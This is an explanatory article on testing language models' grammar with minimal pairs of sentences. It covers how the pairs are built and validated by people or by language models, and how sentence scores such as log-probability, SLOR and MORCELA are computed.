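# Testing what language models know about grammar with minimal pairs of sentences

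## What is a minimal-pair test of a language model?

A minimal-pair test measures how much of a language's grammar a language model has picked up from text. A language model is a system trained on text that assigns a probability to any string of words. Researchers give the model two sentences that differ in one respect, one acceptable to speakers of the language and one not, and check which of the two gets the higher probability. The two sentences together form a minimal pair. A well-known pair builds on an example from Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, a study of one type of neural network:

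- The keys to the cabinet are on the table.
- \*The keys to the cabinet is on the table.

Linguists mark an unacceptable sentence with an asterisk. A present-tense English verb agrees in number with its subject, which here is the plural "keys". But the noun closest to the verb is the singular "cabinet", so a system that matched each verb to the nearest noun would favour "is". Linguists call a noun like "cabinet" an attractor.

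A model passes this pair if it gives the first sentence a higher probability than the second. It does not have to produce either sentence or explain the rule. Marvin and Linzen (2018), in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, require only the right order within each pair. They reject the stricter requirement that a model give every ungrammatical sentence a probability of zero, because most applications need some tolerance of errors.

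A model that chose at random would pass half of all pairs, so passing a single pair means little. Researchers therefore test each contrast with many pairs, which together form a paradigm. They report pair accuracy, the share of pairs in which the acceptable sentence scores higher. A score somewhat above 50% doesn't prove that a model knows grammar. Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019) report that a simple model that considers only the last few words scored 61.2% on *BLiMP*, a large set of English pairs.

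### How a model assigns a probability to a sentence

A language model assigns a probability to each word that could come next in a text. In the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give the example "So long and thanks for", after which "all" is likely and "of" is unlikely. Strictly speaking, the model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most English tokens are whole words, but tokens in other languages tend to be smaller. For example, a 12-word German sentence in the same textbook becomes 27 tokens.

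The probability of a whole sentence follows from these next-word probabilities by the chain rule. One multiplies the probability of the first word by that of the second given the first, then by that of the third given the first two, and so on to the end:

P(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × P(w₃ | w₁ w₂) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

In an earlier draft of the textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) give a small example using a model built from 9,332 questions that people asked a restaurant guide. The model predicts each word from only the word before it. The probability of "I want English food" is the product of five probabilities, from the chance that a question begins with "I" to the chance that it ends after "food": 0.25 × 0.33 × 0.0011 × 0.5 × 0.68, or about 0.000031.

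Products of this kind shrink quickly, and for a long sentence the number becomes too small for a computer to store. Programs therefore work with logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. The log-probability of a string is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given what precedes it; for the restaurant sentence it is about −10.4 in natural logarithms. Surprisal is the same quantity with the sign reversed, usually with logarithms to base 2:

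surprisal(w) = −log₂ P(w | preceding words)

The lower the probability a model assigns to a word, the higher the word's surprisal. Psycholinguists, who study how people process language, took an early interest in surprisal because it predicts how much difficulty human readers have with a word.

The restaurant sentence has a total surprisal of about 15 bits, and nearly 10 of them come from the word "English", which rarely followed "want" in those questions. Replacing "English" with "Chinese" makes the sentence roughly six times as probable. Both sentences are equally grammatical, but people in Berkeley asked for Chinese food more often. A sentence's probability thus depends heavily on its topic and word choice, and two unrelated sentences can differ enormously in probability for reasons unrelated to grammar.

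A minimal pair removes most of this. The two sentences about the keys have their first five words in common, so those factors are identical and cancel. The sentences part at the verb, the critical word. What remains of the difference in log-probability is

log P(are | The keys to the cabinet) − log P(is | The keys to the cabinet)

plus whatever difference the choice of verb makes to the probability of "on the table". The outcome depends almost entirely on which verb the model has learned to expect after "The keys to the cabinet".

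It learns this from plain text. Jurafsky and Martin describe pretraining as a process in which the model predicts each next token in a very large body of text. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next more probable. Nobody gives the model a rule of agreement or marks a sentence as wrong. Marvin and Linzen's method requires that the model get no signal about grammaticality at any point. Companies train their chat assistants further on instructions, human preferences and reasoning problems, but researchers can run a minimal-pair test on a model as soon as pretraining is over.

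### Kinds of language model

The oldest kind of language model still in use is the n-gram model, which estimates probabilities by counting how often short sequences of words occur in a corpus. It uses only the preceding n − 1 words. After "the keys to the cabinet", a 2-gram model predicts "are" or "is" from "cabinet" alone. A 5-gram model uses four words, which just includes "keys", but adding "old" before "cabinet" puts the subject out of range. Since any number of words can stand between a subject and its verb, no fixed n is large enough. N-gram models now serve mainly as a baseline, since a test that one of them can pass does not require much grammar.

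Recurrent neural networks have no such limit. They process a sentence one word at a time and update a list of numbers, the network's state, which can carry information over any distance. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, adds gates that regulate what the state keeps and drops, and it was the usual choice when researchers began to test language models this way. Researchers need experiments to find out whether an LSTM learns to carry the subject's grammatical number past "cabinet".

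Transformers, introduced in 2017, have displaced both. Their attention mechanism lets the computation at each position draw directly on other positions in the text, however far away. Left-to-right transformers, such as the GPT series, predict each token from the ones before it, so the chain rule gives a sentence's probability directly. Masked transformers, such as BERT, learn to predict a hidden token from the words on both sides. They do not yield a chain-rule probability, so researchers hide each token of a sentence in turn and add up the log-probabilities of the hidden tokens. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) uses both scoring methods in its comparison of 32 models.

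### Grammaticality and acceptability

Grammaticality is whether a sentence conforms to the rules of a language. Acceptability is how natural speakers judge the sentence to be, which depends on its grammar but also on its meaning and how easy it is to process. The two usually go together, but a grammatical sentence can sound wrong. "The child kicked in the chaos found her way back home" is grammatical, but readers stumble at "found" because they have taken "kicked" for the main verb. Noam Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is also grammatical, but it is meaningless. An ungrammatical phrase can also sound acceptable. The song "Live and Let Die" has the phrase "this ever-changing world in which we live in", and most listeners accept it despite the extra "in".

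Linguists cannot observe grammaticality directly, so they infer it from which sentences speakers accept and reject. These judgements have long been the main behavioural evidence in the study of syntax. A judgement of a single sentence is hard to interpret, because a speaker may reject it for an odd meaning or an unfamiliar word. Linguists therefore compare a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one that resembles it as closely as possible, so that the difference in judgement points to the rule in question. In experiments, people rate sentences on a scale, say whether each one is acceptable, or choose the better of two.

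The last of these, the forced choice, is the closest human counterpart of the test for models. For *BLiMP-RO*, a Romanian set, Popa, Feroiu and colleagues (2026) had 260 people read pairs of sentences and pick the more natural one in each. When one sentence was grammatical and the other was not, people picked the grammatical one in 96% of trials.

With a language model, the test compares the probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences, instead of asking a speaker to choose between them. Warstadt and colleagues accept probability as a stand-in for acceptability only when the sentences match in length and vocabulary. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) also starts from the premise that probability and acceptability are different, and defends the comparison for closely matched pairs. A model is usually said to "prefer" the sentence to which it assigns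 a higher probability, but the word doesn't imply that the model has an opinion.

### What the test adds to other measures

The usual measure of a language model is perplexity, which records how well the model predicts a text it did not have in training. It is the inverse of the text's probability, scaled to the number of words N:

perplexity = P(w₁ w₂ … w_N)^(−1/N)

Lower perplexity is better. One can think of perplexity as the average number of equally likely words the model is choosing among. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with a language of three colour words and the text "red red red red blue". A model that gives each colour a probability of one third has a perplexity of 3. A model that gives red 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each has a perplexity of 1.89, because most of the words in the text are red. On newspaper text, they report a perplexity of 962 for a model that uses word frequencies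 alone and 109 for a 3-gram model.

Perplexity is a limited measure of grammatical knowledge because it averages over all the words in a text. A model can predict a word well because the word belongs to a set phrase or suits the topic, and perplexity doesn't separate these successes from grammatical ones. Constructions that are hard tests of grammar are also rare. Linzen and colleagues estimated that the sequence of nouns before the verb is enough to determine agreement in about 95% of cases in Wikipedia. A model could get the remaining 5% badly wrong with little effect on its perplexity.

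A model with better perplexity can do worse on grammar. Marvin and Linzen cite a 2018 experiment by Tran and colleagues in which a transformer had slightly better perplexity than an LSTM but made three times as many errors on difficult agreement. In *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models*, Hu, Gauthier and colleagues (2020) compared several kinds of model, using four sizes of training corpus and 34 sets of grammatical tests. On the largest corpus, 42 million tokens of news text, a plain LSTM reached a perplexity of 57, better than the 70 of a recurrent network that was also trained on parse trees (diagrams of sentence structure). Yet the network with parse trees did better across the grammatical tests, and the LSTM had the lowest average of all the neural models. *Structural Guidance for Transformer Language Models* (2021) reports much the same for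 transformers, with sharply different grammatical scores for models with very similar perplexities. Perplexity is still useful, since both measures improved with more data in that study, but it doesn't show which constructions a model has mastered.

Another option is to train a classifier. The best-known dataset for this is CoLA, about 10,000 sentences from linguistics publications, each labelled acceptable or unacceptable. Researchers train a pretrained model further on the labelled sentences and see how well it labels new ones. Warstadt and colleagues point out that researchers then can't separate what the model already knew from what it learned from the labels.

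Experiments by Linzen and colleagues show how much labels can teach a model. An LSTM they trained to predict whether the next verb would be singular or plural was wrong in fewer than 1% of cases, and in under 18% even with four attractors between the subject and the verb. Their LSTM language model, trained only to predict the next word, did worse than chance on the harder sentences. Anyone who looked only at the first network would have greatly overestimated how much grammar LSTMs of that size had learned from next-word prediction. A minimal-pair test involves no further training, so it measures only what the model has already learned.

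### From agreement to many languages

*Neural language modeling of free word order argument structure* (2019) traces the use of matched sentences with neural networks to work by Allen and Seidenberg in 1999, though those networks were explicitly trained to judge sentences. The present line of research began in 2016, when Linzen and colleagues applied the comparison to subject-verb agreement. In 2018 Marvin and Linzen added reflexive pronouns such as "themselves" and negative polarity items, words such as "ever" that need a negative or similar context. Broad English collections followed in 2020, including the test sets of Hu and colleagues and the published version of BLiMP, which has 67 paradigms of 1,000 pairs each. Other researchers then built sets for Chinese, Japanese, Russian, Dutch and other languages, mostly one at a time, until Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues automated the work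 in *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (2025), producing more than 128,000 pairs in 101 languages. All of these pairs test only agreement with the subject. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026), which calls minimal pairs a standard instrument, notes that agreement is also the part of Ukrainian grammar that current models already handle well. Among other newer sets, *BLiMPPI* (2026) tests polarity items and has 28 languages in common with MultiBLiMP, and *Targeted Linguistic Analysis of Sign Language Models with Minimal Translation Pairs* (2026) adapts the method to models of sign language.

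## How are the sentence pairs built, and who checks them?

Minimal-pair sets differ greatly in where their sentences come from and how thoroughly they are checked. Native speakers have judged every pair in some sets, while in others hardly any speakers of the language have read the pairs before they are used to test a model. A flawed pair can make a model look better or worse than it is, so the value of a score depends on how the pairs were built and checked.

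### What a good pair needs

The two sentences in a pair should differ in only one grammatical respect. If the unacceptable sentence has two errors, a model can pass by detecting either one, and the result doesn't show which.

The two sentences in a pair should also have the same length and use equally common words. A sentence's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so an extra token or a rare word lowers it whether or not the sentence is grammatical. For BLiMP, Warstadt and colleagues used only contrasts they could illustrate with sentences of equal length that differ in at most one vocabulary item. They measured length in vocabulary entries, so "drop by" counts as one, like "visit". Token counts are harder to match, and Jumelet and colleagues found that models were more likely to choose wrongly when the correct verb form had more tokens than the incorrect one.

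Both sentences should express the same meaning. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* gives an example of a pair that fails on this point:

- Cordelia went to the store herself.
- \*He went to the store herself.

A good model of English may well give the second sentence the higher probability, because people write about some "he" far more often than about a Cordelia. That would be no evidence about the model's grasp of "herself". The paper therefore requires a meaning-matched pair. If m is the message of the grammatical sentence and s′ is the ungrammatical one, then s′ must almost certainly be a failed attempt to express m:

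P(m | s′, error) > 1 − δ, for some small δ

A minimal pair, on this definition, is a meaning-matched pair in which a single error separates the two sentences.

Two sentences that differ by only a small edit can still differ in meaning. GPT-2, a model from 2019, gave the grammatical "The moons emerge" a lower probability than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge". The second sentence could just as well be a slip for "The moon emerges", and people write about one moon much more often than about several. Keeping the noun the same and changing the verb is safer, as in "The moon emerges" and "\*The moon emerge".

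Finally, speakers have to agree on which sentence in a pair is acceptable. BLiMP follows mainstream American English, so it counts "Suzy don't lie" as unacceptable, although speakers of some other dialects would accept it. It also counts "Mary hugged himself" as an error, which assumes that Mary is a woman. Warstadt and colleagues acknowledge that the set could penalise a model for following a different dialect.

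### Templates

People rarely write unacceptable sentences, so researchers have to make them. The most common method is a template, a fixed sequence of slots that a program fills from a word list. For BLiMP, linguists wrote the templates, and the word list had over 3,000 entries, each labeled for form, grammar and meaning, such as whether a noun is plural or refers to something animate. The labels keep the program from producing "The eye visited Irene", except in the one paradigm where an inanimate subject is the intended error.

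An agreement paradigm shows the method step by step. *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026) uses the following template, in which the part in braces occurs n times:

The [adjective] [noun] {[preposition] the [attractor noun]}ⁿ [verb]

The next step is the vocabulary, which here has 25 adjectives, 40 nouns, 88 attractor nouns and 180 verbs. Each verb has a singular and a plural form, and both forms are single tokens. The program draws a word for every slot and writes the sentence out twice, once with each form of the verb. To complete the paradigm, researchers need singular and plural subjects, with and without an attractor of the opposite number. With invented words in the slots, the result looks like this:

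| | No attractor | One attractor |
|---|---|---|
| Singular subject | The tall girl smiles / \*smile | The tall girl near the boys smiles / \*smile |
| Plural subject | The tall girls smile / \*smiles | The tall girls near the boy smile / \*smiles |

The four conditions expose models that pass without tracking the subject. A model that always found "smiles" more probable than "smile" would pass every pair with a singular subject and fail every pair with a plural one, for a pair accuracy of 50%. A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would score 100% without attractors and 0% with one. It would seldom fail on ordinary text, where attractors are rare and long chains of them are rarer still. *What can linguistics and deep learning contribute to each other?* (2018) reports that 0.25% of agreement cases in Wikipedia have three or more attractors. The 2026 set therefore has 700 pairs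 for each number of attractors from 0 to 3, 2,800 in all.

An agreement paradigm can give misleading results if its vocabulary is too small. *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (2021) criticises earlier templates for using only a few hand-picked verbs, since a model might get those right and fail on others. It proposes two scores to replace the usual one. One gives every verb equal weight, to test whether the model's knowledge is systematic. The other measures how much probability the model puts on correctly inflected verbs, to test how it is likely to behave when it generates text.

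A paradigm can also go wrong if some of its subjects allow both verb forms. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, found such a case in QFrBLiMP, a set for Quebec French. The set treats the plural verb as correct in "La majorité des amis de Pierre organisent une fête" ("The majority of Pierre's friends are organising a party") and the singular "organise" as an error. Half of the native speakers who judged the pair preferred the singular, so a model that also prefers it has not made a grammatical mistake.

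Templates give researchers tight control and as many pairs as they want, but the sentences are monotonous. CLAMS, a template set for agreement in several languages, has about 40,000 Russian pairs built from only 126 different words. Incidental formatting can also affect accuracy. *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs* (2020) reports that capitalisation substantially raised an LSTM's accuracy on most of Marvin and Linzen's agreement templates.

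Template sentences can also be odd, like BLiMP's "Sam ran around some glaciers". Warstadt and colleagues consider this harmless because both sentences in a pair are equally implausible. Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023) question this in *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, citing experiments by Sprouse and colleagues in which implausible content may have affected people's judgements even when they chose between two sentences. They also object that simple word-order rules are enough to identify the grammatical sentence in many template pairs.

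### Altered sentences from real text

Researchers can get more variety by taking sentences that people wrote and making them ungrammatical. *RuBLiMP* (Taktasheva, Bazhukov and colleagues, 2024) does this for Russian, using sentences from Wikipedia, news articles and books. A parser analysed the grammatical structure of each sentence. A program then searched the analyses for suitable structures and applied rules written by linguists, which add, replace, swap or move a word or part of a word. For example, in a source sentence about an astronaut who slept in zero gravity, an agreement rule could change the singular verb "spal" ("slept") to the plural "spali".

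If a pair is built from a real sentence, a model may have seen the grammatical version in training and assign it a high probability for that reason alone. Taktasheva and colleagues checked for this using the least probable tokens in each sentence. If a model gave even these a fairly high probability, they treated the sentence as likely training text. They kept only pairs that passed this check for all 25 models in their study, 1,000 for each of 45 paradigms. The finished set has about 86,500 different words.

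The automatic analysis is the weak point, because a parsing error or an overly broad rule produces a bad pair. Twenty linguistics students checked 50 pairs from each paradigm and found 94.35% of the pairs sound.

Jumelet and colleagues faced a harder version of this problem with MultiBLiMP, because no team can write and check rules for 101 languages by hand. They started from treebanks, collections of sentences with grammatical analyses, and replaced verbs with other forms from large tables of inflections. But changing the verb form does not always make the sentence ungrammatical. Turkish "Oğlanlar yürüyorlar" ("The boys are walking") has a plural verb, but the singular "yürüyor" is also correct here and is even more common.

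To catch such cases, they counted how often subject and verb match in the treebanks. When a plural subject comes before the verb, the verb is plural in 98.9% of Dutch cases but only 16.1% of Turkish ones. They discarded a pattern if its match rate was significantly below 90% and kept it otherwise, even if the data were too sparse to tell. In 87 of the 101 languages, at least one pattern had a match rate significantly above 90%. The rest of the set depends on less certain evidence, and people have only spot-checked the pairs.

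### Examples from linguistics publications

Linguists have built such contrasts for decades, and their journals and textbooks cover far more of grammar than any set of templates. The LI-Adger set draws on the journal *Linguistic Inquiry* and a syntax textbook by David Adger. It has 519 sentence types, with eight plausible, hand-built sentences for each. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues arranged these into 2,391 minimal pairs. In one, "John tried to win" contrasts with "\*John tried himself to win".

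Many people have rated the LI-Adger sentences one at a time, and their ratings show that a published asterisk, which marks a sentence as unacceptable, is not always reliable. On a scale where 0 is a rater's average, "John tried to win" scored 1.45 and its partner scored −0.87. But "Sarah counted the change accurately" scored 1.23, and "Sarah accurately counted the change", which has an asterisk, scored 1.21. Speakers find these two equally acceptable, so a model should not lose credit for failing to distinguish them.

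Example sentences in journal articles are also meant for readers who can ignore irrelevant differences. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* cites a published pair in which the acceptable sentence has apples that "fell just a short fall to the lower deck" and the unacceptable one has a submarine that "emerged an abrupt emergence". The two sentences have almost nothing in common except the construction. To exclude such pairs, the study dropped the quarter of pairs whose sentences differed most in spelling. Published examples are also few. JBLiMP, a Japanese set taken from journal articles, has 331 pairs.

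CoLA draws on the same kind of literature but has no pairs. In *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments*, Warstadt, Singh and Bowman (2018) took single sentences, such as "They can sing" (acceptable) and "\*many evidence was provided" (unacceptable), from 23 publications and kept the original authors' judgments wherever they could. They left out sentences that are odd only because of facts about the world, sentences marked only as lacking a particular meaning, sentences that break school grammar rules such as the ban on final prepositions, and sentences with made-up words. They labeled sentences individually because most linguistic theories also predict whether a single sentence is grammatical.

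Labels on single sentences are harder to reproduce. Five doctoral students in linguistics judged 200 CoLA sentences, and their majority judgment contradicted 13% of the labels. Scanning errors account for one or two percentage points of this. The rest may come from dialect differences or from judging the example without the context the linguist gave it. A minimal pair restores some of that context, because the other sentence shows which contrast is at issue.

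### Pairs written by hand or by a language model

Researchers who write their own pairs can choose any construction and keep the sentences natural, but the work is slow. For BLiMP-RO, Popa and colleagues wrote about ten pairs for each of 50 Romanian phenomena. One phenomenon is the rule that "nimeni" ("nobody") needs a second negative word, as in "Nimeni nu a venit", literally "nobody not has come". Handwritten pairs can also contain mistakes, and the team later judged 13 of the 528 items that participants saw to be flawed, for instance because one sentence contained a second agreement error.

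To get a larger set, Popa and colleagues gave a few examples to the language model Claude Opus 5.5, which produced 6,000 more pairs. Two or three people checked each pair, and the team kept the 5,942 on which they fully agreed. The Dutch set BLiMP-NL also combines the two methods. Each paradigm has ten hand-written pairs and 90 that a language model produced and people then checked.

Human checks can remove bad pairs, but they can't add the kinds of sentence that a language model never writes. All four pretrained models that Popa and colleagues tested did better on the generated pairs than on the hand-written ones. For example, EuroLLM scored 91% against 82%. The small models they trained from scratch mostly did no better on the generated pairs. Sentences written by a large language model may therefore suit other large models particularly well, though the two sets of pairs may also differ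 in other ways.

### What human judgements measure

Warstadt and colleagues checked BLiMP with crowd workers in the United States who were self-described native English speakers. Twenty people chose the more acceptable sentence in five pairs from each of the 67 paradigms. The majority agreed with BLiMP's label on 96.4% of these pairs, and individuals agreed with it in 88.6% of their judgements. The researchers kept a paradigm only if the majority matched the label on at least four of its five pairs, which excluded two candidates.

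The 96.4% is thus an estimate from 335 pairs, and nobody judged the other 66,665. Some of the votes behind it were also close. One paradigm contrasts "Who have many women's touring Spain embarrassed" with "\*Who have many women's touring embarrassed Spain". The paradigm met the threshold, but individual judges chose the intended sentence only 61% of the time.

A forced choice shows which of two sentences people prefer, but not how strongly they prefer it or whether they would accept either sentence. BLiMP-RO treats both sentences as grammatical in 20 of its items, with one merely more natural. In these items, participants chose the expected sentence 97.1% of the time, slightly more often than in the pairs with a real error. A near-unanimous choice therefore does not prove that the other sentence is ungrammatical. When Popa and colleagues checked the generated pairs, they asked the more informative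 question of whether the intended sentence was correct, both were, or neither was.

With separate ratings, each person scores one sentence at a time. The difference between a pair's average ratings measures the size of the contrast, which researchers can compare across pairs. Such ratings revealed the near-tie between the two sentences about Sarah. But people use rating scales differently, so researchers have to standardise each person's scores, and a rating reflects a sentence's plausibility and complexity as well as its grammar. Even so, ratings are better than forced choice for identifying labels that are too categorical.

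Researchers disagree about what to do with pairs whose labels people reject. JBLiMP removed candidates that failed a majority vote. BLiMP-NL published graded ratings and kept them separate from agreement with the label. People may reject a good pair because they speak another dialect or find the difference slight. If researchers publish every individual judgement, others can apply a stricter or looser standard later.

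### Language models as judges

A language model could check the pairs in place of human judges, who cost money and are hard to find for smaller languages. Tang and Qu tested this on the only two public sets they could find that include every individual forced-choice judgement: 348 English pairs from BLiMP, each with about 20 judges, and 1,693 Quebec French pairs from QFrBLiMP, each with 12. They dropped another 18 French pairs because the two sentences were identical. They counted a pair as disputed if no more than half of its judges chose the intended sentence, and found 19 disputed pairs in English and 112 in French.

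The language models Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna served as validators. Each judged every pair by forced choice and rated each sentence separately from 1 to 5. For comparison, Tang and Qu drew panels of one, three and five people from the human judges and used the remaining judges as the standard. They repeated the draw 1,000 times. In the table, recall is the share of disputed pairs that a validator flags, and agreement is the share of all pairs on which it matches the majority of the remaining judges.

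| Validator | English recall | English agreement | French recall | French agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 0.47 | 0.869 | 0.50 | 0.862 |
| Three people | 0.46 | 0.919 | 0.50 | 0.913 |
| Five people | 0.44 | 0.934 | 0.49 | 0.929 |
| Language models, forced choice | 0.09–0.20 | 0.937–0.953 | 0.38–0.46 | 0.903–0.914 |
| Language models, ratings | 0.38–0.52 | 0.812–0.901 | 0.68–0.75 | 0.735–0.790 |

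On the English pairs, the models' forced choices agreed with the human majority more often than a panel of five people did, but the models missed most of the disputed pairs. Both results are possible because disputed pairs are rare. A validator that always repeated the official label would agree with the majority about 95% of the time and find no disputed pairs. BLiMP labels "James is pleasant to flee from" as better than "James is apt to flee from", but people split evenly on this pair, and all seven validators, including a majority vote of the three models, missed it.

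Ratings uncovered more disputed pairs but also raised many false alarms. Depending on the model and the set, they flagged 5.4% to 23.2% of the pairs that at least three quarters of the judges supported. No validator scored higher than a single human judge on a measure that combines recall with the share of flags that were correct. The English comparison is imprecise because it depends on only 19 disputed pairs, and the gap there between the best validator and a panel of three people was not statistically significant.

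The false alarms matter more than their number suggests, because they are more common among pairs that the tested models also get wrong. Tang and Qu tested ten open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on both sets. On pairs that people supported, the models' accuracy was 18.9 percentage points lower when Gemini's ratings had flagged the pair. Accuracy was lower on flagged pairs in all 70 combinations of model and validator. In one French pair, 92% of the judges preferred "matériaux" to "médiums" as the word for a painter's materials, but all seven validators flagged the pair, and only two of the ten models gave the intended sentence the higher probability.

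Pairs that a person flags are also hard for models, so Tang and Qu compared the validators' flags with a person's. Pairs flagged by a single person were 13.7 points harder for models than the rest, and the gap was larger for each of the seven validators. This is likely because the validators and the tested models were trained on similar text and share the same preferences, but Tang and Qu did not test this directly.

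Deleting every pair that Gemini flags removes many pairs that models get wrong and people get right. It raised the models' accuracy by 5.6 points, while deleting equally many random pairs left accuracy unchanged. On the French set, this filter removed 426 pairs, but people had disputed only 85 of them. Llama 3.1 8B scored 87.6% on the full French set, 90.1% without the pairs that people disputed, and 93.3% without the pairs that Gemini flagged. On the English set, the human and automatic filters led to the same average score.

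Tang and Qu then fixed their whole procedure in advance and repeated it on 756 Dutch pairs from BLiMP-NL. Flagged pairs that people supported were again harder, by 13.4 points, and the gap had the same direction in 66 of 70 combinations. The other results were weaker. Only one validator flagged pairs that were significantly harder than those flagged by a single person, and the human and automatic filters again gave nearly the same average score.

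The ranking of the ten models hardly changed on the English and French sets, with at most two of the 45 pairs of models swapping places. A set filtered by a language model can therefore still show which of two models is better, but it can overstate how close both are to human performance. Tang and Qu recommend sending flagged sentence pairs to human judges instead of deleting them, and using more than one judge, because a panel of three people outperformed every language model on both sets.

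## How is a model's preference between two sentences scored?

The standard score of a sentence is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. Some researchers score only part of the sentence or correct the sum for length and word frequency. Masked models need a different score. These choices can change which sentence in a pair scores higher.

The pair about the keys and the cabinet shows the calculation. The numbers below are invented and use natural logarithms.

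| | With "are" | With "is" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The keys to the cabinet | −18.0 | −18.0 | 0.0 |
| are / \*is | −1.2 | −2.9 | 1.7 |
| on the table | −5.0 | −5.3 | 0.3 |
| Whole sentence | −24.2 | −26.2 | 2.0 |

The sentence with "are" has the higher sum, so the model passes. The sums are in natural logarithms and differ by 2.0, so this sentence is about 7.4 times (e^2.0) as probable as the other.

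A left-to-right model also needs some preceding text to predict the first word, so Popa and colleagues put a beginning-of-text marker before each sentence. Without a marker, the first token has no probability and is left out of the sum. That does no harm here because both sentences begin with "The", but if the sentences in a pair had different first words, the scores would miss part of the contrast.

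### The whole sentence or the critical word

In the table, the verb accounts for 1.7 of the 2.0 difference. The other 0.3 comes from "on the table", which this imaginary model predicts slightly less well after the wrong verb. A researcher could ignore those last words and compare only the verb's scores, −1.2 and −2.9. The result would then depend only on the prediction that the agreement rule governs, so accidental differences in later words could not affect it.

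This works only if the words where the sentences first differ are comparable. In BLiMP's pair "Who have many women's touring Spain embarrassed" and "\*Who have many women's touring embarrassed Spain", those words are "Spain", a noun, and "embarrassed", a verb. A model might assign a higher probability to either one for reasons unrelated to the rule. Both sentences contain both words, so comparing scores for the whole sentences is fairer.

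SyntaxGym, a benchmark based on the test sets of Hu and colleagues, scores a critical region of one or more words. Sinha, Gauthier and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Language model acceptability judgements are not always robust to context*. Each item has two to four versions of the same sentence, and a model passes an item only if it gets several comparisons between them right. An agreement item could require "is" to be more probable than "are" after a singular subject and less probable after a plural one. A model that always preferred "is" would pass half the pairs in an ordinary paradigm but none of these items. With two comparisons per item, random guessing would succeed 25% of the time, so a score of 60% is further above chance here than on BLiMP.

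### Length and word frequency

The plain sum puts sentences with more tokens or rarer words at a disadvantage. The simplest correction for length is to divide by the number of tokens, |s|:

mean log-probability = log P(s) / |s|

Lau, Clark and Lappin (2016), in *Grammaticality, Acceptability, and Probability*, illustrate the effect of word frequency with "I saw a cat" and "I saw a yak", which are about equally acceptable although "yak" is much less probable. To correct for both length and frequency, they use the syntactic log-odds ratio, or SLOR, which Pauls and Klein had introduced for another task:

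SLOR = (log P(s) − log Pᵤ(s)) / |s|

Here Pᵤ(s) is the sentence's unigram probability, the product of its tokens' overall frequencies. Suppose "cat" has a log-frequency of −9 and a log-probability of −7 after "I saw a", while "yak" has −14 and −12. The context raises each word's log-probability 2 above its log-frequency, so "I saw a cat" and "I saw a yak" have the same SLOR.

The following invented example shows that the corrections can reverse a result. Sentence A has 8 tokens and sentence B has 7. Their unigram log-probabilities are −64.0 and −58.8.

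| Score | Sentence A | Sentence B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | −32.0 | −29.4 | B |
| Mean log-probability | −4.0 | −4.2 | A |
| SLOR | 4.0 | 4.2 | B |

If A is B with one more token, that token has a log-probability of −2.6. It lowers the sum, but it raises the mean because it is easier to predict than the average token in B. Dividing by length therefore removes a penalty on long sentences but also rewards padding with predictable words. SLOR adjusts for how common the extra token is, and B scores higher again.

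To decide which score is best, researchers compare the scores with people's ratings of single sentences. Lau and colleagues introduced errors into sentences from the British National Corpus by machine-translating them into other languages and back. People rated the resulting set of 2,500 sentences on a four-point scale. The scores of a recurrent network correlated with the average ratings at 0.32 for the plain sum, 0.39 for the mean and 0.53 for SLOR. One person's rating correlated with the average of the others at about 0.67.

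On sentences from English Wikipedia, a score based on a single word did better than SLOR, at 0.62 compared with 0.57. It uses the word that the model predicts third-worst relative to the word's frequency. Lau and colleagues reasoned that an error often makes one word abnormally improbable. Averaging over the whole sentence dilutes this signal.

Results with other models have varied too. *Do We Need Neural Models to Explain Human Judgments of Acceptability?* (2019) reports that SLOR did not perform well with its models. Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, recalls that the best score for the transformers BERT and XLNet was one called PenLP, which ignores frequency and corrects for length less strongly than the mean does:

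PenLP = log P(s) / ((5 + |s|) / 6)^0.8

For the invented sentences A and B it gives −17.2 and −16.9, so B wins, as it does with the plain sum.

Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues (2025), in *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?*, therefore fit the corrections to each model. Their score, MORCELA, has two adjustable numbers:

MORCELA = (log P(s) − β log Pᵤ(s) + γ) / |s|

With β = 1 and γ = 0, MORCELA is the same as SLOR. They estimated β and γ from human ratings of 1,450 sentences from *Linguistic Inquiry* and measured the fit on ratings they had held back. For two families of transformers, Pythia and OPT, MORCELA correlated with the ratings better than SLOR did, by up to 0.17. Its correlation was still well below 0.86, the correlation between the ratings of two random halves of the participants.

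The fitted values show that SLOR corrects too much. In the Pythia models, β was always below 1 and tended to fall as the models got larger, probably because larger models are better at predicting rare words from context, such as the name of a chemical in a scientific article, and so need less compensation for rarity. γ was always positive, which raises the scores of short sentences relative to long ones. In the smallest models, this length term produced most of the improvement, while adjusting β alone produced little or none.

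MORCELA can be hard to use because it requires human ratings, which many languages lack. Like SLOR, it also requires word frequencies from the model's training text, which companies often don't publish. Tjuatja and colleagues estimated these frequencies for OPT from 100,000 texts that the largest OPT model in their study generated. Popa and colleagues used Romanian Wikipedia and a sample of web text for the pretrained models they tested.

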